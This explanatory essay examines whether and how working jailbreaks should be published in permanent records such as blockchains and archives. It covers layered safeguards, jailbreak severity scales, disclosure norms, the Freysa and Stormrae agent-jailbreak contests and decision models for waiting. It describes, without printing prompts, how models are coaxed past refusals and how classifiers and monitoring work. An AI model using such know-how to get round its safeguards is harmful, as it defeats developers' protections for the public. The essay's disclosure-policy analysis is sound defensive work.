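# Irreversible public records of working jailbreaks and their tradeoffs

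## What a jailbreak is and what it means to disclose one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers add safeguards because a model that can explain how a vaccine works may also be able to help someone grow a pathogen. Most jailbreaks are ordinary text that anyone with an account can type or paste, so they are easy to copy and publish. People describe them in research papers, collect them in public datasets, and post many of them on social media. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, link the social media posts to how hard it is to find the proper reporting channels.

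An irreversible record is a public record whose contents no one, including its author, can in practice remove or redact. Examples include text written to a blockchain or copied by many independent archives, whereas an author can usually delete a social media post. A working jailbreak in an irreversible record stays readable regardless of what people later learn about the harm it does.

### How developers protect a deployed model

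A developer that runs a model on its own servers can put several safeguards between a user and a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Claude Fable 5 is the Anthropic model that a US export-control order took offline from June 12 to July 1, 2026.

The innermost safeguard is the trained refusal. During training, the developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The model generalizes, imperfectly, from examples rather than checking requests against a list of forbidden sentences. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes jailbreaks to this way of learning, arguing that a boundary learned from examples will always leave some harmful requests on the permitted side.

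Safeguard classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Because classifiers also make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. This blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a range Anthropic calls the safety margin. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that it would block some legitimate questions.

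Other safeguards act on people and accounts. Access controls limit who can use a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Developers can also monitor past conversations for patterns of misuse and close the accounts of attackers they catch. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data for this monitoring, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

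A jailbreak may defeat one of these layers without defeating the others. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of what looked like forbidden answers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Pliny had coaxed the model past its refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but that the classifiers run separately and overcoming a refusal does not switch them off. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5. The company was judging its own product, and readers had only screenshots to go on. Still, a forbidden answer from the model does not by itself show that the other safeguards failed.

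Banning the person who found a jailbreak doesn't stop others from using it once the prompt is public, because any reader can paste the same text from a new account. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have even less protection. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to use classifiers or monitoring, so the model's trained refusals may be the only safeguard left.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

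Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they can get past the classifiers. A minor jailbreak gets answers only within the safety margin, the material that the classifiers block even though it is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behavior and little else. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, partly because real attacks tend to have several steps and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them.

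Sources define a universal jailbreak slightly differently. Anthropic, writing about cybersecurity, counts a jailbreak as universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behavior. CNAS grades universality on a scale, from a single prompt, to many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. A jailbreak that unblocked every hacking request but no biology requests would be universal for Anthropic but only at the middle level of the CNAS scale. Developers also usually grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves. Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in the minor category. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who look for jailbreaks from outside the companies, point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers have a reason to give low grades because they have reputations to protect.

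No known model resists every jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found that every system it examined for a December 2025 report could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Universal jailbreaks are harder to find, though how much harder varies by model and over time. CNAS recounts that in January 2026 attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defense without finding one, and that in April AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple techniques that were already public.

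*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, ranks the robustness of four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Publishing a jailbreak can lower that cost, because an attacker can copy in seconds what may have taken specialists months to find.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum on the last score, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. Severity can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. This jailbreak would have been serious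 before anyone else could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### Non-disclosure, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers argued about publishing dangerous findings long before language models existed, and people who report jailbreaks have borrowed their vocabulary. Those arguments are usually about vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. CERT/CC, a US center that mediates between the people who find vulnerabilities and the vendors who must fix them, sets out the options for disclosure in its guide *Disclosure Choices*.

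Under non-disclosure, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps quiet, sometimes because a contract obliges them to. The hope is that attackers will not find it themselves. CERT/CC notes that data on how well this works are hard to get, since the flaws are hidden by definition. Full disclosure means publishing everything, typically with code that demonstrates the attack, and sometimes without warning the vendor first. Its supporters want users to know what they are exposed to and other researchers to be able to check the finding. Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developers first and publishing after a fix or an agreed date. The agreed period of silence is called the embargo. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* stresses that the reporter and developers negotiate the timetable, whereas under what people used to call "responsible" disclosure the reporter set it.

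In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the security writer Schneier (2001) recounts that people who found a flaw used to tell the vendor privately, and that after 1988 CERT collected such reports, verified them and published them once a fix existed. Vendors had no reason to hurry, and many flaws stayed open for years. Frustrated researchers began publishing full details on mailing lists, which shamed vendors into patching but also gave attackers the same information. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called this "information anarchy" and named five pieces of malicious code that had followed researchers' demonstrations. The compromise was to give vendors time before publication, and by 2001 CERT allowed 45 days and Microsoft was proposing 30. In January 2007, Schneier's *Debating Full Disclosure* described advance notice as normal procedure and argued that it worked only because vendors knew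 publication would follow. Schneier was an advocate of full disclosure, but the incentive is real enough, and an embargo with no end date amounts to non-disclosure.

A head start helps only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, and AI has made that assumption less safe. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote to an open-source security mailing list that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable by others, and to stop bothering with embargoes for such reports. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that other maintainers receiving similarly large numbers of reports seemed to agree. This is an impression among overworked maintainers rather than a measurement, but they are the people who have to run the embargoes.

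Disclosure customs are even less settled for jailbreaks. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, examines how far the software disclosure model applies to AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the two bodies welcomed disclosure programs but left open how public they should be. Even a well-run embargo determines only who learns about a jailbreak and when, so someone still has to decide how much detail the eventual publication will include.

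### Six levels of detail

A public record of a jailbreak can hold anything from a bare notice to the dangerous material itself.

| Level | What the record holds | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | That someone has found a jailbreak | A reason to take care, or to go looking |
| 2. Class and models | The kind of technique and the models affected | A narrower place to look |
| 3. Prose description | How the technique works, in general words | A method to try, given skill and time |
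| 4. Reusable template | Attack text with a gap for the request | A tool that may serve many requests |
| 5. Exact prompt | The complete text that worked | An attack to copy and paste |
| 6. Harmful output | What the model produced | The dangerous content, with no model needed |

A level 5 record is a verbatim record. The levels are ordered roughly by how much work a record saves an attacker, and the largest jump is probably from the prose description to the template. Schneier saw the same jump in software. Once an automatic tool exists, the user's skill stops mattering, and in Schneier's estimate the danger rises by orders of magnitude. Security people call such a tool a working exploit, and templates and exact prompts are the closest equivalent in jailbreaking.

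Disclosing a jailbreak at one level of the scale doesn't always disclose the levels below it. For example, a person who posts a screenshot of the answer and crops out the question has published the output without the prompt. A model fix, meaning any change that stops a known jailbreak, can make a published prompt useless, but instructions for a weapon work just as well after the fix. With a universal jailbreak, there is almost no difference between publishing a template and publishing an exact prompt, because a reader can take the published text and swap in a different request.

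People who publish on jailbreaks already stop at different points on this scale. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models for an industry consortium and disclosed their work only partway through level 2. They name the models, give each an overall grade, and report how well broad categories of attack worked across all eight. They withhold the prompts, templates and code, the specific attacks they used, and how each model fared against each category. They did so partly because of the danger, but also because developers could train their models to pass a published test and because the results for single models were too imprecise to print with honest margins of error.

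Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers publicize their work "at a high level" once a fix is in place or a set period has passed. Their proposal seems to allow a prose description of the jailbreak but doesn't mention the template. CNAS treats openly publishing a technique and openly publishing a prompt as separate steps when it assesses how far a jailbreak has spread.

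Withholding detail has drawbacks. Schneier complained that vendors dismissed vague reports as theoretical, and that without demonstration code nobody outside the vendor could check whether a patch worked. Both problems arose to some degree in the dispute over Pliny's screenshots. For software, CERT/CC describes a compromise called limited disclosure, in which the finder withholds the demonstration code but says enough for users to protect themselves. It is less clear what chatbot users could do with an equivalent warning, because the developer controls nearly all the ways to fix the problem.

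### Correctable, retractable, tamper-evident, irreversible

People often confuse four properties that affect what can happen to a record after publication. A record is correctable if someone can fix an error in it while the rest stays up, as an editor does with a wrong date in an online encyclopedia. It is retractable if someone can withdraw all of it, as a landlord does with an advertisement once a tenant has signed. It is tamper-evident if any change leaves a visible trace. For example, anyone can tear a page out of a notary's bound register, but the page numbers will show that it is missing. A record is irreversible if its publisher can't recall the copies, as with a printed newspaper by the afternoon, when a few hundred thousand households have it.

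The most important distinction is between tamper-evidence and irreversibility. The numbered pages reveal a removal but don't prevent it. The scattered newspapers make removal practically impossible, but a forger could alter a single copy and a casual reader might never notice.

Irreversible records can still be corrected. When a newspaper prints a false report, a correction the next day undoes a good part of the damage. A correction would not help with a working jailbreak, because the harm comes from the text being accurate. Retraction, which withdraws the whole record, or redaction, which removes part of its content, would help, but neither is possible with an irreversible record.

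Maple and colleagues planned for that situation even though they were publishing an ordinary report. They reasoned that "published results cannot be recalled", so they treated every disclosure decision as irreversible and weighed each item by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical one. This assumption is cautious for a document on a website, since the publisher can at least stop distributing it, but accurate for text on a blockchain or in a widely copied archive. The central question for such permanent records is which of the six levels, if any, belongs in them.

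## How a record becomes impossible to withdraw

Some records are irreversible by design, such as those on a blockchain. An ordinary web page also becomes irreversible once people have copied it so widely that its author cannot find every copy.

### Permanence by design

A blockchain is a ledger kept in matching copies by many independent computers, called nodes. To record a document on one, a person usually first computes the document's hash, a short string of bits that a fixed mathematical procedure derives from the text. With the common procedure SHA-256, the hash is 256 bits long whether the document is a sentence or a book. Changing one comma produces a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a text from its hash unless the text is short or predictable enough to guess.

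The person then sends the network a transaction containing either the hash or the text itself. The nodes check the transaction and add it to a block, a batch of recent transactions. Each block also contains the hash of the block before it, which makes old entries hard to alter. If the operator of one node edited an entry from last year, that block's hash would no longer match the one in the next block, and the other nodes would reject the altered copy. A forger would have to rebuild every later block and get the network to accept the result, which on a large chain requires controlling a dominant share of the computing power or money that secures it.

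In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) suggested using blockchains as permanent public records of accidents and mistakes by AI systems, and pointed to aviation, where sharing such data has made flying safer. A company could not quietly delete an embarrassing incident from such a record. All three worked at Algovera, which funded AI projects through blockchains, so they had a stake in the idea, but companies burying their failures is a real problem.

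Clifton and colleagues added that the guarantee holds only if the network is strong enough. The operators of a chain with only a handful of nodes could agree to rewrite its history or shut it down. Large chains also discard some data. Base, a blockchain that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched, posts its transactions to temporary storage on the larger Ethereum network, whose nodes delete them after about 18 days. Older transactions stay readable because Base node operators and independent archives keep them.

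### Fingerprint on the chain, text somewhere else

Space on a blockchain is expensive because many computers have to store the same data, so developers often put only a hash of the text on the chain and keep the text elsewhere. For example, *Technologies Used in the Freysa AI Move Project* (Hoang, 2025) describes a hackathon project that let people pay to send messages to an AI character. Each payment carried a hash of the player's message. The server found the payment on the blockchain, checked that the hash matched the message, and only then passed the message to the model. The messages and replies were stored in an ordinary central database.

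This arrangement lets anyone who has the text check that nobody has changed it, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will stay available. If Hoang's team deleted the database, the hashes would stay on the blockchain for good, but nobody could rebuild the messages from them.

A record in content-addressed storage is harder to withdraw than one in a company's database but less permanent than one on a blockchain. In a network such as IPFS, a file's address comes from its hash, so an edited file has a different address and cannot pass for the original. Anyone who holds the file can serve it under the same address, but it disappears once nobody keeps a copy.

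| What is on the chain | Where the text is | If the publisher deletes its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | On the nodes | The text stays readable |
| A hash | In the publisher's database | The text is gone unless someone copied it |
| A hash | In a content-addressed network | The text lasts while anyone else stores it |

Real systems can mix these arrangements. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes AI agents that handled real money. Users' settings and strategies were public on the blockchain, while the operator's own system linked records of what the models did to hashes of the prompts. An outsider could read the strategies without asking anyone but needed the operator's cooperation for the rest.

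Storing only a working jailbreak's hash on the blockchain is much safer than storing the full text, because the hash is useless to an attacker and the publisher can still delete the text. But saving money is a weak reason to expect people to do this. Most jailbreaks are no longer than a few pages, and on the cheaper blockchains the cost of storing that much text would rarely stop someone who wanted it there. So readers can infer very little about whether the attack text is permanent from a claim that a contest or report is "on-chain".

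### What Freysa put on the blockchain

Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and was instructed never to give it away. From November 22, 2024, anyone could pay to send it a message and try to persuade it to release the money. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported that 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won $47,316. The stakes were low for everyone except the players, since the winning message released prize money rather than dangerous knowledge, but the same storage question would arise with a more harmful attack.

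Players paid their fees in ether, Ethereum's currency, on Base, and 70% of each fee went into the prize pool. The payments are on a public blockchain, so anyone can look them up to settle disagreements between press accounts about how expensive the messages became. The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting* reports that the fee eventually reached $4,500, which The Block gives only as the cap. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, a post on the programmer's blog, puts the final fee at $444.36. Willison's figure is much closer to the calculated fee, since a fee that starts at $10 and rises by 0.78% with each message comes to about $420 at the 482nd.

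The conversation seems to have been on the website. Willison found what appeared to be the winning exchange by looking through the site's source code. The Decoder credits its screenshot of the exchange to Freysa.ai and reports that the organizers had made public the website's code and the contract that handled the money. Neither account mentions message text on Base.

The crypto research outlet Alea Research claims that "everything happens on-chain with cryptographic verification", but gives no technical detail. The same article divides an unclaimed prize into shares of 20% and 90%, so it is not a careful source. Freysa may have put hashes of the messages on Base. Hoang's project, which Freysa inspired, did something similar on another chain, but that is weak evidence of what Freysa did.

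Freysa's designers later used hashes more heavily. The commentator onchainlu describes the system as of early 2025 in *Freysa*. When Freysa relied on an outside web page, a secure server signed a statement containing the page's hash and the time, and the statement went on the blockchain. When engineers updated the agent, the old version combined the hashes of everything in its memory into a single hash so the new version could detect any change. Both methods prove that data is authentic, but neither would recover deleted data.

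### Red Sentinel's immutable histories

Red Sentinel, a proposed platform for similar contests, would keep a record of the attacks as well as the payments. Its undated white paper, *Gamified AI Red-Teaming with Cryptographic Proof*, describes contests in which a company puts up a bounty to test an AI system and attackers pay a fee for each attempt. A panel of language models judges whether an attack succeeded. If nobody succeeds within 14 days, the company can take back what is left in the pool. The platform would keep the attack histories, including the prompts, the system's replies and the verdicts, as "immutable, portable attack records" stored partly on a blockchain and partly on Walrus, a decentralized storage network.

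The designers' list of risks includes the possibility that public attack data "teaches reusable jailbreak strategies". Their remedies include delaying disclosure, anonymizing it, and limiting sensitive material to researchers. The company under test could also choose whether the full history is visible to everyone (public mode), to approved parties (selective mode), or only to itself (private mode).

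Delayed disclosure can fit with immutability, but only if the unencrypted text stays out of public storage during the delay. The platform could publish a hash on the day of the attack and the text months later, so readers could check that nobody had altered it. It could also store the text in encrypted form and release the key later, though a leaked key would expose text that nobody could remove. The white paper doesn't specify either design. Under both, the text can't be withdrawn once it is published, even if a company that agreed to a 90-day delay learns on day 91 that the attack still works on other products.

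Anonymized disclosure is harder to reconcile with a permanent record. Hiding the attacker's identity is difficult because the attacker uses a cryptocurrency wallet to pay the fee and collect the bounty. The wallet need not carry a name, but anyone who links it to a person can link the attack to that person too. Editing the prompt or reply to anonymize it changes its hash, so readers can no longer verify it. The designers could avoid this by hashing each part of the record separately, which would let them withhold one part and still prove the others. They would have to do this before the first attack, because a hash can't be split afterward.

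The private mode weakens the platform's main argument. The white paper objects that companies keep test results in private dashboards and may present them selectively, yet a company in private mode could show investors its good results and withhold the rest. Payments might reveal the failures, since a bounty leaving the pool suggests that someone broke the system. That would be a fairly good design, because the public would learn that an attack had succeeded without learning how. Only the public mode delivers everything the white paper advertises, and in that mode the platform would publish working attacks word for word.

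Red Sentinel may not have built any of this. The white paper often uses the present tense, but its roadmap puts tamper-resistant history in the third of five phases. Walrus users pay to store a file for a set period, so the text of an attack history stored there would last only as long as someone kept paying, whatever the blockchain recorded about it.

### Stormrae's contest on Solana

The largest of these contests took place on Solana, another blockchain, where the company Stormrae ran an agent called King Arthur. In *Stormrae Hosts Record Breaking Solana-Based AI Challenge With 15,000 Participants* (2026), a press release republished by the crypto news site The Defiant, Stormrae reported that 14,959 people submitted 64,526 prompts, and that five people succeeded and shared more than $28,000. That is about one success in every 13,000 attempts. The press release doesn't identify the underlying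 model, so the rate can't be compared with results for other systems.

Stormrae says that Solana lets agents pay out rewards and "record results transparently on-chain". It doesn't claim that the prompts are on Solana, and a result could be a single line recording which wallet won. The company has a commercial reason to keep the prompts elsewhere. It describes its business as producing datasets for training and testing AI, and it would struggle to sell a dataset that anyone could read for free. This is a guess about its motives, but any company that runs contests to collect attack data would have the same incentive.

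None of these cases is a documented example of a company writing working attacks in full to a blockchain. Red Sentinel comes closest, but its histories were still a proposal when it wrote the white paper.

### Permanence by copying

Freysa's winning message became hard to withdraw once others had republished it. By November 29, 2024, a week after the contest began, Willison had copied it from Freysa's website to his blog, where it was still online in late October 2026. The Decoder published a screenshot of it, and Alea Research linked to the full conversation. The message would have survived even if Freysa's organizers had taken down their site the next morning.

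The best evidence about how long jailbreaks last on the ordinary web comes from *Do Anything Now* (2024), by Shen and colleagues, which examined 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 131 communities that shared them. Over the year, the prompts increasingly moved from discussion communities to websites that collect prompts, and 28 accounts kept improving theirs over more than 100 days. The researchers tested the prompts on six models and found five prompts that worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

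The finding shows that a highly effective attack on those models, which are now several generations old, could stay in public view for eight months without any special technology. It doesn't show that the prompt was impossible to remove, since nobody may have tried. The move to collection sites probably made removal harder, because a person who deletes a forum post has no control over a site that has already copied it. Once people start improving a prompt, there are also many versions to find.

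Copies also accumulate elsewhere. Programmers share code on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can make a fork, a personal copy of a whole project. If the owner deletes the original, the forks remain. Web archives save pages automatically, often before the author reconsiders publishing them. The Internet Archive, which runs the largest, considers requests to remove pages, but its decisions don't affect copies in other archives.

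Researchers also gather attacks into datasets. The security company Lakera ran a game called Gandalf in which players tried to trick a model into revealing a password, and according to Red Sentinel, it released 279,000 of more than 40 million prompts. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a smaller collection from a contest to make an AI payment agent break its rules. The organizers received 4,750 attempts and cut them to 4,371, mostly by dropping empty messages. They also removed seven that contained personal information, which they could not have done if each message had gone straight to a blockchain. Once researchers release a dataset, they can still publish a cleaner version, but they can't replace the copies other people have downloaded.

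Training data is the least understood of these routes. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which very probably includes some published jailbreaks. But there is little direct evidence of how many are included or how they affect the models. Shen and colleagues studied where people shared prompts, not what developers trained on. Red Sentinel and Stormrae both promote attack records as training material, but neither names a model trained on its records. Maple and colleagues were reasonably cautious about developers training on published tests, but they had not observed it happening.

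Even if a jailbreak enters the training data, the model may not be able to reproduce it. Developers may also include known attacks on purpose, to teach the model to refuse them. Once a model is trained, though, nobody can delete one page from it the way they can from a website. A developer could filter the text out and retrain, but this would be very expensive and would not change open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

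### What the law can still compel

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person require an organization to erase personal data about them in certain circumstances, such as when the organization no longer needs the data. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and for some research. This right would seldom apply to an attack prompt, which is usually about a model rather than a person. It could apply to the name of the person who wrote the prompt, or to private details inside it like those in the seven messages that *APort Vault* removed. A wallet address can also count as personal data if someone can link it to its owner.

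The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. The Board advised organizations not to store personal data on a blockchain if doing so would conflict with data protection principles. It did not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law, and it warned that an organization that had made no provision for deletion might have to delete the entire blockchain. A few companies running a private chain may be able to do that, but it is hard to see who would carry out the order on a public chain with thousands of nodes around the world. The realistic options have to be chosen before the data is recorded, and they are to keep it off the chain or to encrypt it so that destroying the key makes it unreadable.

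Laws against illegal content could cover a jailbreak's harmful output but often not the prompt that produced it, since a prompt may contain nothing illegal and still make a model write something that is. In the EU, a 2021 regulation lets national authorities order websites to remove terrorist content within one hour, including instructions for making explosives or other weapons for terrorist purposes. The Digital Services Act applies more generally and requires companies that host other people's content to accept reports of illegal material and decide what to do about them. These laws help least with exact prompts and reusable templates, which let an attacker produce new harmful material.

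An order to remove a text also works only if someone is able and willing to carry it out. Courts and regulators can reach search engines, hosting companies and the websites that most people use to read a blockchain. If those companies block a text, far fewer people will come across it. This helps even though the text remains on the nodes. Blocking also helps when a host in an uncooperative country keeps a copy on the open web, but that host, unlike a blockchain, can later decide to delete it.

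### How much a ledger adds

Writing a jailbreak to a blockchain adds very little permanence if the jailbreak is already famous. Forums, collection sites and archives kept the prompts in *Do Anything Now* online without a blockchain. A blockchain makes more difference to an attack that hardly anyone has noticed. On an ordinary website, an author who regrets a post within the hour can usually delete it before many people have copied it. On a blockchain, the author loses that chance within seconds or minutes, even if nobody has read the post yet. Obscure texts also tend to vanish from the web as sites close and people stop paying for hosting, whereas a blockchain's nodes keep a text along with everything else, whether or not anyone is interested in it.

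A ledger can also make an attack easier to trust, which may matter more than keeping it online. Many jailbreaks on the web never worked, have stopped working, or lost a crucial line when someone copied them. Shen and colleagues built a test set of 107,250 questions to measure the harm such prompts could do, and singled out only five of 1,405 as highly effective. Red Sentinel's public mode would do much of that sorting by publishing the exact text of each attack with a verdict on whether it succeeded and cryptographic evidence of which system it succeeded against. This would help anyone looking for an attack to reuse, as well as customers and auditors.

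The accident records that Clifton and colleagues had in mind don't need the attack text on the chain. To stop a company from hiding a failure, the chain only has to permanently record that the failure happened, when, and to which system, along with a hash of the full report. The report itself can be stored where its keepers can still edit it.

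## Deciding whether to publish when publication cannot be undone

Someone who finds a working jailbreak usually has to guess how much harm publishing it would cause. The guess often improves with time, because a developer may fix the flaw or other researchers may discover that the technique also works on models the finder never tried. An author who posted the text on an ordinary website can take it down if it turns out to be more harmful than expected. An irreversible record can't be taken down, so the author can act on such information only by waiting for it before publishing.

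### Option value

In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about the natural environment worked out how to value this kind of waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in a paper of the same year, developed the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information a person gains by putting off an irreversible decision.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. The owner knows what crops would earn but not what the forest is worth. Keeping the forest for now leaves both choices open, but clearing it can't be undone. In the OECD's example, an owner who waits and finds the forest valuable gets 320 by keeping it, compared with 140 from clearing it at that point. If the forest proves ordinary, the owner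 gets 140 by clearing it, compared with 60 from keeping it.

A conventional analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it for good, and favors the option with the higher expected value, the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes. The OECD's stricter rule adds waiting as a third option, so clearing now must have a higher expected value than waiting too. Quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better immediate commitment. It can be positive even if the owner isn't risk-averse, but the owner gains nothing by waiting if no new information will emerge.

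The early results covered all-or-nothing choices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) concluded that the results also hold for decisions about how much to do, except in two cases they considered somewhat special. This matters for jailbreaks because a publisher can choose how much detail to include. A publisher who records only that a jailbreak exists can add the exact prompt later, but cannot remove it afterwards.

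### A worked example

In this illustrative example, publishing a jailbreak has a benefit of 10, because other researchers can study it and customers learn about the weakness. The harm has a 0.9 probability of being mild (2) and a 0.1 probability of being large (60). If the harm is large, the author retracts the text, which avoids a share r of that harm. The value of r is 0 on an irreversible record and would be 1 on a perfectly retractable one.

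Publishing now is worth:

10 − (0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 60 × (1 − r)) = 2.2 + 6r

The alternative is to wait until it is clear which case holds, and then publish only if the harm is mild. The delay costs a tenth of the value, since the finding is less useful by then. Waiting is worth:

0.9 × 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 6.48

The first 0.9 is the probability that the harm is mild, and the second is what remains after the loss from delay. If the harm is large, the finder never publishes and gets zero.

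Publishing at once beats waiting only if retraction would prevent more than about 71% of the large harm (r above about 0.71). On an irreversible record, publishing now is worth only 2.2, and waiting is worth almost three times as much. Publishing now would still pass a conventional analysis, because it is better than never publishing. The benefit has to exceed 7.8 to pass that test, but about 32.5 to beat waiting.

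The result depends heavily on two of the guesses. The table shows how much of the large harm a retraction would have to prevent for publishing now to be better than waiting.

| Probability of large harm | Delay costs 10% | Delay costs 30% | Delay costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Publish now in any case | Publish now in any case | Publish now in any case |
| 5% | 58% | 7% | Publish now in any case |
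| 10% | 71% | 47% | 23% |
| 20% | 78% | 67% | 57% |

If the loss from delay is 10%, publishing now is better, even on an irreversible record, when the probability of large harm is below about 1.6%. A finder who is confident that a jailbreak is minor therefore has little reason to wait. But it is hard to tell a 1% probability from a 5% one with a few tests on one model. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

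Delaying publication can also do a lot of harm. If criminals are already using a jailbreak and publication would help other developers block it, waiting months could destroy most of the benefit. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues more generally that delay can miss a key window as well as gradually reduce the benefits. Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where postponing an expensive commitment allows more irreversible warming.

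The example favors waiting by assuming that it always reveals which case holds. A finder who learns nothing and publishes anyway at the end of the delay gets 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98. With an irreversible record, waiting is still better than publishing immediately if the chance of learning which case holds is above about 5%. If retraction could prevent half of the large harm, that chance would have to be above about 29%.

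There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in real decisions. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. But in a survey of 158 people about improving an Iowa lake, respondents were willing to pay over 75% less if they had to give up the chance to learn more. The Costa Rican result is probably the better guide for jailbreaks, since an error in the harm estimate can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

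### When anyone who holds the finding can publish it

So far the example has had one finder, but several people often know the same jailbreak. They may have worked together, or found it separately by combining already public techniques. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze what happens when any one of them can publish without the others' consent.

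Suppose that publishing a jailbreak would do more harm than good, and that each person who holds it has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. If one person holds it, the chance of publication is 10%. If ten people hold it and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). With twenty people, it is about 88%.

If ten people hold a working jailbreak and any of them can publish it alone, the most optimistic one decides for the group, even though the group's average opinion may be quite accurate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen when nobody is selfish or unusually careless. The effect is weaker if the holders make the same mistakes, for example because they all rely on the same test, since ten holders then add little to the risk from one. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem also exists,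 in a milder form, for actions that people can undo. The other nine might persuade the tenth to delete a blog post, but nobody can remove a jailbreak from an irreversible record.

Bostrom and colleagues include the hydrogen bomb among their historical examples. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

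One remedy is for each person to set a higher bar for publishing. In one model, projects are as likely to be good as bad, and people's estimates contain random errors about as large as the differences between projects. With two people, each should act only if the project looks better than neutral by about half the size of a typical error. With four, the margin should be a full typical error. Another remedy is a majority vote. If five people each have a 10% chance of error, the chance of a harmful publication falls from 41% when any of them can publish alone to under 1% when they vote. But the holders must know about each other to vote, and consulting more people about a jailbreak also spreads it. Someone who can't consult the others can still consider how they would probably vote.

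*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse applies in full only to naive people. A careful person would notice that their own decision matters only if everyone else stays silent, and that this silence is a sign the others think publication is harmful. Suppose publication starts out equally likely to be good or bad, and five people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time. One favorable impression raises the probability that publication is good to 75%, but if the other four people all had unfavorable impressions, it drops to about 4%.

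But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, no one can learn anything from the silence. The stable solution is for each person with a favorable impression to publish only some of the time, about 15% in a group of fifteen. A harmful finding then gets published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their own impression and 2% if they talk to each other and decide by majority vote.

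Existing institutions also limit the curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug that may have side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small risks of disaster, and gives future AI as an example of all three. By this reasoning, the curse should also matter for irreversible records, because no later stage can catch a mistake once the text is recorded.

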